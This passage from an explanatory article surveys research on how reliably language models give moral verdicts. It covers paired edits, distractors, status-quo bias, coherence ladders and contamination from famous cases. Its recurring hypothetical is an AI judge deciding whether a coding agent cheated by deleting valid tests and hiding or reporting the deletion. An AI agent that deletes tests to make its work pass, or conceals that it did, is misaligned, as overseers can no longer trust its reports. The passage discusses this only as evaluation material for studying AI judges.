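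$$r(1-n)+(1-r)n-n=r(1-2n)$$

With *n* at 0.08, a measured difference of 22 points means that *r* is about 26%. For a system that answers at random, *n* is 0.5, so the difference is zero whatever the value of *r*. Repeating each question and taking the most common verdict reduces the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with three runs of each unaltered quarrel.

They also measured how much a model wavers on a single case, using normalised entropy. For *K* possible verdicts, with *p* the share of samples that gave each one, the formula is

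$$NE=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if every sample gives the same verdict and 1 if the samples are spread evenly over all the options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 15 samples per case, with five possible verdicts. If 12 samples blame the narrator and 3 blame the other party, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign gives about 0.50. Dividing that by the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, gives 0.31.

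The number depends on how many options the protocol offers. The same 12 to 3 split gives 0.72 instead of 0.31 if there are only two possible verdicts, so we can't directly compare values from different answer formats. The formula also doesn't account for which verdicts the model gives, so three stray answers of "no one is at fault" would give the same 0.31 as three that blame the other party.

### Estimating the weight of each feature

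Paired edits test one feature at a time. To compare several, an evaluator can generate hundreds of records in which permission, honesty about the deletion, the correctness of the test and the file name vary independently. The weight of permission is the difference between how often the judge returns "cheated" without permission and with it, averaged over the other features. If those rates are 70% and 55%, permission lowers the rate of "cheated" verdicts by 15 percentage points.

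The best-known example of this method is the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to a wide range of models. According to MINT Research's survey of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, Ahmad and Takemoto found effects above 0.9 for GPT-4 where the human effects were about 0.6. A model can thus favour the same side as people but much more strongly, and a count of matching verdicts could easily miss this difference. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also treats noticing a relevant feature and weighting it correctly as separate skills.

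A feature's average weight can mislead when it interacts with other features. Permission might lower the rate of "cheated" verdicts by 30 percentage points when the agent openly reported the deletion, but have no effect when the agent hid it. If half the records are of each type, the average effect is 15 points, which describes neither type. The evaluator can look for such interactions, but only among features that somebody thought to vary.

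How the options are presented can also distort the weights. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' responses, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up. If the option to spare the pedestrians always comes first, a preference for the first option will look like concern for pedestrians. Randomising the order and the labels helps separate the two.

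### Ladders

A ladder is a series of versions of a case in which one feature grows step by step. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses five-step ladders to test AI agents that have to choose an action. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. The harm grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The researchers wrote each step in five wordings and ran each version 100 times to separate the effect of the harm from that of the wording.

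As the stakes rise, an agent may keep to one choice or switch once, but it shouldn't go back and forth. Libert and colleagues measure this by dividing the net change from the lowest stakes to the highest by the total movement. Suppose a judge sees agents that deleted 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 valid tests, and says "cheated" in 20%, 40%, 70%, 50% and 80% of runs. The net change is 60 points and the total movement is 100, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Some movement is due to chance, and with 500 runs at each step, their correction for this raises the ratio to about 0.65.

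Ladders are useful for contested cases because they need no agreement about where the verdict should change, but they are easy to pass. A judge that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, and so does one that becomes steadily more lenient as the agent deletes more tests, because the measure allows movement in either direction. Increasing the feature must also push the verdict in the same direction at every step. This may not hold in another scenario, where an agent considers selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. A small extra fee might buy something useful, while a fee of half her monthly pension would plainly hurt her. Libert and colleagues also worry that training models to score well on their measures could encourage rigid rule-following, so they recommend using the measures as a check and not as a reward.

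### Looking inside the model

The methods described so far use only a model's answers. Researchers with access to its workings can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature of the case, such as whether the user gave permission, from those numbers. If the probe predicts the feature accurately on new records, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it to reach its verdict.

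To test this, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. They can copy activity from one version of a prompt into another, or remove it, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant". Liga and colleagues did this with models that complete phrases like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that alters the answer might respond to moral content, to any request to judge conduct, or just to the word "morally", so they wrote matching phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and gave the models each phrase with and without "morally". Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the phrases.

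Many internal features that had looked moral responded mostly to the word "morally". The models did have information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they ranked the annotators' answer highest among five options 81–92% of the time. But when the researchers disrupted the activity that carried this information in eight models, the preference for the better of two moral phrases fell by only 2–11% in seven of them. A probe would have detected the information without showing how little the verdict depended on it.

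The same mistake is possible with the deleted test. A component that seems to detect cheating may instead respond to the word "cheat" in the question. Liga and colleagues worked with open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't run such experiments on the large commercial models that companies use as judges.

### Asking the model why

An explanation that an AI system gives after its verdict may be a rationalisation, so asking for one, though much easier than other tests, may not reveal what the verdict rested on. MINT Research describes a study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models relied more on duties when they reasoned before a verdict, and more on consequences when they explained it afterwards. If an explanation simply reported what had produced the verdict, its timing shouldn't change the kind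 of reason it gives.

An explanation's tone is not much of a guide either. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, explanations became more assertive when the researchers retold the same quarrel in the third person. A reader could easily mistake the more assertive tone for a sign of a stronger case against somebody.

An explanation is still useful as a lead because it names a feature that the evaluator can change. Suppose the judge says the agent cheated, and explains that nobody had allowed it to edit tests. The evaluator adds the permission and asks again. If the answer changes to "No" but stays "Yes" in the documentation control, the explanation has some support. If the judge still answers "Yes" and now cites a problem with the agent's report, the lack of permission probably wasn't decisive, though the judge may have had two sufficient reasons and mentioned only one.

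### Deciding which features are relevant

All these tests assume that someone has already decided what should matter, which depends on the question. As Chen and colleagues point out, a change of tone is irrelevant to whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but relevant to whether the tone is suitable. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should change the verdict, since changing two words can reverse the right verdict while rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same. If an agent removed a test file, for example, changing the file's name from `test_dates.py` to `test_calendar.py` should not affect the verdict, but changing it to `test_obsolete.py` might, because that name suggests the agent had a good reason to remove it.

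Evaluators who save time by asking a language model which edits are relevant are testing one model against another's opinion, which Kilov and colleagues (2026) compare to students marking each other's homework. They had two experts check a sample of the added details, covering 30 cases, and the experts agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. Their test compares the features a model lists before and after the additions, so nobody has to judge whether the list is right. A model that lists the same wrong features both times would pass, so the method relies on separate evidence that the model does well on the original cases. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which way each edit should move the verdict, and set a minimum level of agreement in advance.

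Relevant changes can also be drawn from psychology. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses variations known to flip human moral judgments, such as how emotionally vivid a case is or how close the people involved are to each other. This is a good test of whether a model reacts as people do, but it doesn't show that people are right to react that way. Many would call it a fault in a judge to be swayed by vivid description.

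Some additions to a case are both evidence and rhetoric. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a narrator admit "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a harsher verdict could have been a reasonable response to new information or a reaction to how the narrator came across. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context, even though the researchers checked their distractors by hand.

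The difficulty is greatest for contested cases, because people may disagree about the features as well as the verdict. Some engineers think that openly reporting a deletion means it wasn't cheating, while others think it was cheating that the agent admitted. If the verdict flips when that feature changes, the evaluator can't count the flip for or against the judge without taking a side. Libert and colleagues avoid much of this problem by adding facts that should settle the matter for everyone. In the chemical leak, for example, a manager gives the agent permission to intervene, so that everyone with a stake or a say in the decision supports the same action. The researchers check for a correct answer only in the altered version, so the original case can remain contested. They admit that this still requires debatable judgments about whose agreement is needed and who has the authority to give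 permission.

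## What have such tests found?

Many published tests use moral cases. In these tests, models mostly keep their verdicts when someone edits a trivial detail, but often change them when a different narrator tells the same story.

### The same quarrel, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each of their 2,939 Reddit quarrels. Three versions had a trivial edit, which removed a sentence, changed a detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the narration, one by moving the story into the third person and the other by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's own phrases. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers read 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all kept the original conflict. Four models from early 2025 or earlier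 then judged every version, giving the verdict before the explanation.

| Model | Flips after a trivial edit | Flips after new narration | Flips after a persuasive cue | Cases where three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
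| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor and conclude that trivial edits do little more than noise does. That is a bit generous to the models, because the columns measure different things. The last one counts a case if any of three runs disagreed, whereas a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the most common of the three. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a case and gives the less likely one with probability *p*. Then

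$$P(\text{three runs disagree})=3p(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{a new run differs from the majority})=p(1-p)\,[1+4p(1-p)]$$

The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so noise alone should flip roughly 3–6% of verdicts, compared with the 7.5% that flipped after trivial edits. The gap is clearest for GPT-4.1, where noise accounts for at most 2.6 of the 7.3 percentage points. Trivial edits therefore probably change a few verdicts, although some of those changes may be justified, since deleting a sentence can remove real information.

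Changing the narration flipped far more verdicts than noise could explain. The third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person versions 21.3%. In 37.9% of the quarrels, the verdict stayed the same after the trivial edits but flipped when the narration changed. The new verdicts tended to blame one party less often and everyone or no one more often. Of all the flips in the experiment, 58% changed whether the narrator was found at fault, which matters to the person asking.

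It is less clear how many of these flips are mistakes. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a sensible reader might trust it less than a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also accept that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an action seems. The instructions may have differed between formats too, since the paper describes them as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another. Still, a person who wants advice about a quarrel is unlikely to know that writing "she" instead of "I" could change the answer.

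One of the persuasive cues backfired. A man wrote that his girlfriend, who often becomes very anxious after caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. In the original version, three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The altered version replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The researchers expected this to help him, because models often side with the user, but three models now blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", although he had done the same thing in both versions.

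Most verdicts were more stable than the one in the tea case. Only about one in nine changed after a persuasive cue, whereas the tea case began with a verdict that no one was at fault, the kind that changed most often. The paper gives two rates of change for such verdicts, 30.2% and 54.0%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Verdicts that blamed the other party changed only 8.9% of the time. Self-justification backfired on average, but raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

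The 10.8% can't be read as a failure rate, because the persuasive cues can be evidence as well as rhetoric. Even in the tea case, a man who asks whether he was wrong shows more concern for his girlfriend than one who insists he was right.

Repeating the same question gives an evaluator who can't write altered versions some idea of which verdicts are fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried this on 200 quarrels and found that the more a model wavered between identical runs, the more often its verdict flipped after an edit. The strength of the link is unclear, because the correlations across the four models range from 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract but from 0.23 to 0.49 in its body. Wavering could therefore explain anywhere from 5% to 50% of the variation in flips. They estimate that a verdict had a 15–25% chance of flipping after an edit even when the model almost always repeated itself,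 compared with 35–55% when it wavered a lot. A steady verdict is thus only weak evidence that an edit wouldn't flip it. These comparisons also kept the protocol fixed, and changing the protocol flipped about as many verdicts as changing the narrator, or more.

### An unrelated story before the question

In everyday use, a question often reaches a model after a lot of unrelated text. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026) tests whether the mood of that text affects the model's verdict. The idea comes from experiments on people, some of which found that pleasant smells made them more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed stories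 about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

In the main experiment, the model read a story and then chose between two actions by answering "A" or "B". Some choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured the probabilities of the two answers directly, so the verdicts are unreflective in the strictest sense. The most striking result came from a small Meta Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After unpleasant stories, its probability of choosing the right action in the easy cases fell by more than 30% on average.

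Much of that fall had little to do with mood. The same model also did worse after pleasant and neutral stories, which suggests that any extra text disrupted it. Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones measures the emotional effect better, because the model reads a story in both cases. In that comparison, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by a little over 10% in the worst case.

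The size of the distraction also matters. In a second experiment, the irrelevant stories were about sixteen times as long as the questions, averaging 941 characters to the questions' 57. Unpleasant stories raised one small model's probability of answering "It's wrong" by over 20%. The effects were smaller in a third experiment with long Reddit quarrels, where the largest was a rise of about 7% in verdicts that everyone was at fault.

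Three of the four models in the text experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant shift in the second and third experiments. The results are therefore a concern mainly for people who use a small, cheap model as a judge, and give little reason to expect a large model to condemn an agent because the record opens with an unpleasant story.

### Doing nothing, and keeping what exists

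Other tests change which option counts as the default. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines two biases that can distort a quick answer. The first is omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that results from acting. The models showed this bias more strongly than people do. The second is yes/no bias, a tendency to favour one of those answers whatever the question. Many of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice changed when the researchers reversed the wording.

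The yes/no bias is easy to check for. An evaluator can ask an AI judge "Did the agent cheat?" and then, in a separate conversation, "Did the agent act properly?" about the same record. If the judge answers "No" to both, its verdict depends on the wording. Omission bias is harder to assess, because many philosophers think there is a real moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The models gave this difference more weight than people did, but that doesn't show they were wrong to give it any.

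A study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo tested a similar preference, for existing policies. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a science news report from ScholarPeer, describes one pair of questions about wind turbines. A political staffer asked whether to make the turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

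The researchers built 24 policy dilemmas about subjects such as biodiversity and consumer freedoms. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. If each chatbot approved plans up to some maximum trade-off and rejected those above it, these averages would correspond to a maximum of about 34% for a new plan and 70% for an existing one, so the preference for existing plans isn't confined to close calls.

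ScholarPeer also gives the result as odds, which were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares matching questions, since such models tend to produce a higher ratio.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing one has its own drawbacks and because a policy in force may have survived scrutiny that a new idea has not. These reasons probably can't justify doubling the acceptable cost, especially when the question mentions neither. The chatbots showed no clear preference for the status quo when they suggested recipes or home heating. They answered in prose, which another AI system then sorted, so some may have reasoned before they reached their advice.

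This is also one of the few results that cover recent systems. Two models from 2026 had the same preference. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so comparing several AI judges would probably not expose this preference.

### Changes that move people

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026) tests responsiveness by varying dilemmas in ways drawn from moral psychology. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill the gang's leader. One kind of variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example that it would prevent a greater loss of life. Another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and another makes the victims members of "your family". The final collection had 302 dilemmas, though not every variation suited every dilemma.

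The researchers gave the original dilemmas and their variations to 22 models with written reasoning switched off. They asked each question 60 times, using three wordings and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Each kind of variation made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed rules strictly shifted about as much as those that didn't, so knowing how strict a model is on ordinary cases is little help in predicting how much a change of context will affect its judgments.

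In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted by about as much as the models' did. They shifted most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8 points), the change that had the largest average effect on the models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react as they did to the variations. For example, GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the originals, but the rank correlation between its shifts and theirs was about 0.5 for vivid suffering and below 0.3 for family ties.

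These correlations are rough. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The researchers list one correlation for each kind of variation for the best-aligned model from each of six developers, and only three of those 18 correlations exceed that threshold. The study gives fairly good evidence that models respond to context, but weak evidence about which models respond as people do.

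It is also unclear how much of the response is desirable. Many people think family ties can justify breaking some rules, but a vivid phrase such as "terrified screams" is harder to defend as a reason. Spelling out the benefit adds little that the original dilemma didn't already imply, so a large shift there looks more like a reaction to emphasis than to a new reason. All three variations lengthen or change the text, and all three moved the models in the same direction. In the distractor study, the small Llama model became less likely to follow moral rules after any story. Testing a neutral sentence of similar length would show how much of the 5 to 15 points depends on the variation's content.

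The researchers could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. A developer who did this would have to decide in advance how much each kind of context ought to count, which is what people disagree about in contested cases.

### Picking out what matters in an untidy story

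All these experiments use cases that somebody has already written up. As Kilov and colleagues point out in *Discerning What Matters*, a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details like the weather and the furniture, uses loaded words like "steal", and ends with a question that shows where the dilemma lies. A reader can assume that whatever remains is relevant. Real records are not filtered this way. A coding agent's log, for example, may run to thousands of lines, with the user's permission to edit tests in just one of them.

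In the first of two experiments, Kilov and colleagues had six models and 22 members of the public analyse 12 published cases, including the well-known one about Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. For each case, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. A separate group of 590 people then compared pairs of these analyses and chose the better one on each of the five tasks, without knowing who had written either.

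In this experiment, the models did at least as well as the public on every task, and four of the six were significantly better at identifying the relevant features. But the advantage was modest. The strongest model, GPT-4o, had an estimated log-odds of 0.33 over the human answers, so it would win about 58% of such comparisons.

The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of stories, with moral language removed and irrelevant details mixed in. The researchers added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters. Three models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would win about 41% of comparisons, down from 53% in the first experiment. The other three models and the philosophers were no better or worse than the public. None of the models differed significantly from the public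 in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

The researchers selected the human answers in these comparisons for quality. For each case, they chose the best of four to six answers from members of the public. They looked for real moral features and considered responses, and where several answers qualified, for the most extensive and persuasive justifications. They did the same for the philosophers, keeping the work of nine out of twelve. For the models, they used the first of five attempts. The first experiment therefore suggests that a typical model answer matched or beat a good human answer. Selection also makes the second result less damaging to the models, but it doesn't explain the drop between the experiments, because the researchers selected human answers in both.

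The raters are another source of uncertainty. On average, 72–73% of them agreed with the majority about which answer was better, compared with the roughly 64% expected if eight raters chose at random. They agreed more than chance would predict but still disagreed a lot, and lay raters may have preferred a style of writing to a better analysis. The cases may also have favoured GPT-4o, which edited the new stories and was among the models that did not fall behind.

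The drop is hard to attribute to any one cause. The new cases were unpublished, used less loaded wording, contained more irrelevant details, and had different human writers and raters. A model could have done worse because it had never seen the cases, because it had relied on words like "steal", or because the irrelevant details distracted it. An overseer would want to know which of these weaknesses a judge had. With only 12 cases in each experiment, a few unusual stories could also have made a large difference.

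### A larger test with a different result

The same research group later ran a much larger test of distraction alone. Kilov and colleagues generated about 4,500 cases in 2026 and selected 1,000, spread evenly over four areas of social life and covering 50 combinations of moral concerns. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, add irrelevant details to each case. A stronger version added details that might matter morally in other circumstances but not in that one. Other versions used the emotional stories from the distractor study or put the case inside an unrelated chat.

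Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the models picked out much the same features with and without the distractions. A weak model with half a billion parameters failed badly on the noisy cases, so the test can detect at least severe failures. Lazar concludes that recognising what matters in a written case "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may miss smaller weaknesses.

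The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one compared models with people, while the later one compared each model with itself, so a consistent oversight would count against a model only in the earlier study. Models also improved in between, and stories written by a language model may be easier for another model to read than real ones. The later study is better evidence about distraction, because it varied only the distraction and used far more cases. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because generated cases built from standard moral themes may resemble much of the models' training data.

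Lazar also says that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. The published experiments support only part of this. Four models beat the public on the familiar cases, but none did on the new ones, which were the only cases the philosophers analysed.

### Naming a feature and using it

A model's list of relevant features is easier to inspect than its quick verdicts, but a model that lists the right features may still give bad verdicts. For example, a judge could name the user's permission as relevant to the deleted test and still answer "Yes, it cheated" whether or not the user had given permission. Liga and colleagues found something similar inside smaller models, which contained information about the relevant standard but made little use of it when choosing between phrases.

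The first experiment in *Discerning What Matters* hints that a model can be good at one of these skills without being good at another. GPT-4o was significantly better than the public at identifying features, weighting them and giving reasons, but not at reaching a clear conclusion. Llama 3.3 was the only model that did better than the public at reaching a clear conclusion, and it had no significant advantage at identifying features. This is weak evidence, because a significant result for one model and a non-significant one for another don't show that the two models differ. Kilov and colleagues also note that they did not design the experiments to measure how the skills relate.

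The comparison using emotional stories seems more direct but is still limited. The stories moved verdicts in one study and barely affected lists of features in another, but the large shifts in verdicts came from very small models, and GPT-4.1 hardly moved in two of the three experiments. A proper test would use the same models and cases for both tasks, and would ask for the list and the verdict in separate conversations, since a verdict given after the list would be a reasoned one.

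Lazar similarly distinguishes recognising reasons from being disposed to act on them. He says his group has worked mostly on recognition, and calls the value of that work for alignment a bet that might turn out wrong. Until someone tests both skills together, a good list of features shows only that a model can recognise what matters when asked.

### Do a model's preferences fit together?

A judge's verdicts may each seem sensible but be inconsistent with one another. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which Lazar wrote with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, tests models for this with ladders of seven statements that differ in the amount of one good or bad thing. An invented example runs from "one stranded hiker is rescued" to "fifty stranded hikers are rescued". Models put the statements on each ladder in the expected order with about 97% accuracy.

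The harder test compares each rung with something off the ladder, such as "a town library gets a new roof". The model has to say which of the two it prefers, 20 times for each rung, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. If the model prefers more rescues to fewer, the share of trials that the hikers win should never fall from one rung to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 outside statements, each model produces 3,000 of these seven-point curves. The score is the share of curves with no reversal, so higher is better. (Lazar's essay describes the score the other way round, as the share with a violation, but the figures he gives make sense only on the paper's definition.)

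The best models scored between 70% and 80%, which means that at least a fifth of their curves had one or more reversals. They could rank the rescues almost perfectly when comparing them with each other, but still get the order wrong when comparing each one with the library roof. A version of GLM 4.5 that had only been through pretraining scored 10%, so later training seems to make preferences much more coherent.

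Chance must account for some of the reversals. Suppose that the hikers' true chance of winning is 50% on one rung and 60% on the next. With 20 trials on each rung, the hikers will win fewer trials on the higher rung than on the lower one about 21% of the time, even though the model's preferences are coherent. A curve has six such steps and fails if any one of them reverses, so the score reflects chance as well as real incoherence. The problem mostly disappears when the model almost always prefers one side, because the results then hardly vary.

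Lazar reports that coherence was lower on statements further from the subjects covered by alignment training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct and values. His explanation is that a pretrained model contains a jumble of possible characters, and alignment training makes one of them dominant. That character may have settled preferences on familiar subjects, while on unfamiliar ones the model reverts to the mix of characters. If he is right, an AI judge could be coherent on every case its developers thought to train it on and erratic on novel ones. His group has not yet tested this explanation.

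Alternatively, models may have weaker preferences about subjects that this training didn't cover. Their choices would then be closer to even, which would produce more reversals by chance. Running several hundred trials on each rung instead of 20 would help distinguish the two explanations, because chance reversals would become rare while real ones would remain.

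## How do familiar cases in the training data distort verdicts on new ones?

A judge can also get a new case wrong because it looks too familiar. Data contamination occurs when a model's training data included the case, or one like it, and this distorts the model's verdict. If the model has memorised a test case along with the accepted answer, its test score will be too high. If a new case resembles a famous one, the model may give the famous case's verdict even though the facts have changed.

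The effect on scores is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the cases in a test and gets all of those right, while its accuracy on the rest is *a*. Its score is

$$s=m+(1-m)a$$

If a model has memorised 40% of the cases and gets 70% of the others right, it scores 82%. Someone who knew *m*, the memorised share, could calculate the 70% from the score, but outsiders can seldom search the training data. UAB Reporter exaggerates when it claims that language models have "essentially memorized the entire internet", including experts' moral questions and the commentary on the answers, but the claim is probably close to the truth for cases as famous as the runaway trolley. A model can also get credit for wrong answers if it has memorised an answer key that contains the same mistakes.

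Resemblance to an old case often helps in judging a new one. If an agent copies the expected test answers into its program, a judge that has seen a hundred such agents should give the usual verdict. Reusing a verdict is a mistake only when the new case differs in a way that should change it.

### The surgeon and the transfusion

The best-known examples of this mistake come from medical ethics. Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang described them in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025), a commentary from Mind Matters News, a site sceptical of AI, reprints much of the detail.

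In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father have a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they picture a surgeon as a man. Soffer and colleagues changed the story to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

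The other example is a standard dilemma in which parents refuse, for religious reasons, a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding them as if they had refused.

The researchers put each question to seven models ten times. Ten runs can reveal a habit, but a model that makes a mistake 26% of the time will still get all ten right about once in twenty sets of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study shows that this kind of error occurs, but not how often current models make it. Mount Sinai, which announced the findings, says the team plans to test a wider range of clinical examples.

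In the surgeon case, a model may have assumed that the user misremembered a famous riddle and answered the original, as a person might. This is harder to believe of the transfusion case, where the parents' consent is a plain clinical fact and the advice could do harm. But we can't tell from the examples alone whether a model missed the new fact, treated it as a mistake, or registered it and gave the familiar answer anyway.

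An evaluator could learn more by varying the wording and the facts separately. In the invented results below, the new wording changes the setting and replaces the transfusion with another life-saving treatment. The figures are error rates, judged by the usual view that doctors should seek to override the parents' refusal but have nothing to override if the parents consent.

| | Parents refuse | Parents have consented |
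|---|---|---|
| Famous wording | 2% | 40% |
| New wording | 12% | 10% |

Both effects of contamination appear here. The famous wording makes the judge look 10 points better than it is on the original facts and adds 30 points of error on the changed ones. An evaluator who tested only the famous case would find a 2% error rate and miss the 40% rate on the changed facts. The evaluator could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the parents had consented, to check that it can read the changed fact.

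Soffer and colleagues report that some medical schools have begun to use ChatGPT-based ethics tutorials. A tutorial built on classic cases would show students the chatbot's answers to the cases it handles best, and they might then trust it with a patient whose case only resembles a classic one.

### Why a familiar pattern can outweigh a stated fact

The likely cause is how language models are pretrained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that because these models learn to predict text, they do better on tasks that involve common text, even when how common the text is should not affect the answer.

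One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13 shifts letters by 13 places and rot-2 by two. The procedure is the same, but internet users have long used rot-13 to hide spoilers and punchlines, whereas rot-2 is rare. A cipher also has only one right answer, so a model's errors can't be explained as differences of opinion.

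To isolate the effect of the shift, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1(\text{shift})+\beta_2(\text{length})+\beta_3(\text{probability of the text})$$

This formula is shortened. The full version has separate terms for the number of characters, the number of input and output tokens, and the probability of the input and the output. If the shift still has an effect with these terms included, longer or less probable sentences can't easily explain the result. The shift did have an effect when GPT-4 decoded messages (*p* < 10⁻⁷) and when it encoded them (*p* < 0.01). For GPT-3.5, the effect was clear only in decoding. It got just 2% of rot-13 encodings and no rot-2 encodings right, which left almost no room for a difference to show.

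A small *p*-value means that an effect is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. The researchers also had to estimate the probability of each sentence with GPT-2, an older model, because they couldn't consult GPT-4's training data. Both models they tested are now several generations old. Still, the experiment supports the idea that familiarity can affect accuracy even when the logic of the task stays the same.

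Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how the same thing could happen with the surgeon. It describes what a good predictor of text would do, and not necessarily what happens inside a model. Let *S* be the familiar story and *F* the added sentence that the surgeon is the boy's father. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{mother}\mid S,F)}{P(\text{father}\mid S,F)}=\frac{P(\text{mother}\mid S)}{P(\text{father}\mid S)}\times\frac{P(F\mid \text{mother},S)}{P(F\mid \text{father},S)}$$

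Suppose that in the training data the story ends with "mother" a thousand times as often as with "father", and that the added sentence is a hundred times as common in the versions that end with "father". The odds are then 1,000 to 1 divided by 100, or 10 to 1 in favour of "mother". The sentence has lowered the probability of "mother" from 99.9% to about 91%, which is not enough to make "father" the likelier ending. If the sentence were ten thousand times as common in the "father" versions, the probability of "mother" would drop to about 9%.

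A person who reads a sentence changing a fact in a famous riddle would normally treat that fact as decisive. The sentence is weaker evidence for a model predicting the text that follows, because some people who write such a sentence have made a slip and go on to give the usual answer. If this explanation is right, more famous cases need more emphatic corrections. An evaluator could test this by stating the changed fact once, then repeating it, then adding a warning that this is not the usual version.

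Medical exams provide related evidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that models did worse on mARC-QA, a set of questions that depart from standard medical texts, than on conventional medical questions. The paper compares this to the Einstellung effect, in which people miss the method a new problem needs because they stick to one that worked before, and cites the hypothesis of McCoy and colleagues as a possible cause. Comparing these question sets isolates the effect of familiarity less well than comparing the ciphers does, because the unusual questions may also be harder for other reasons.

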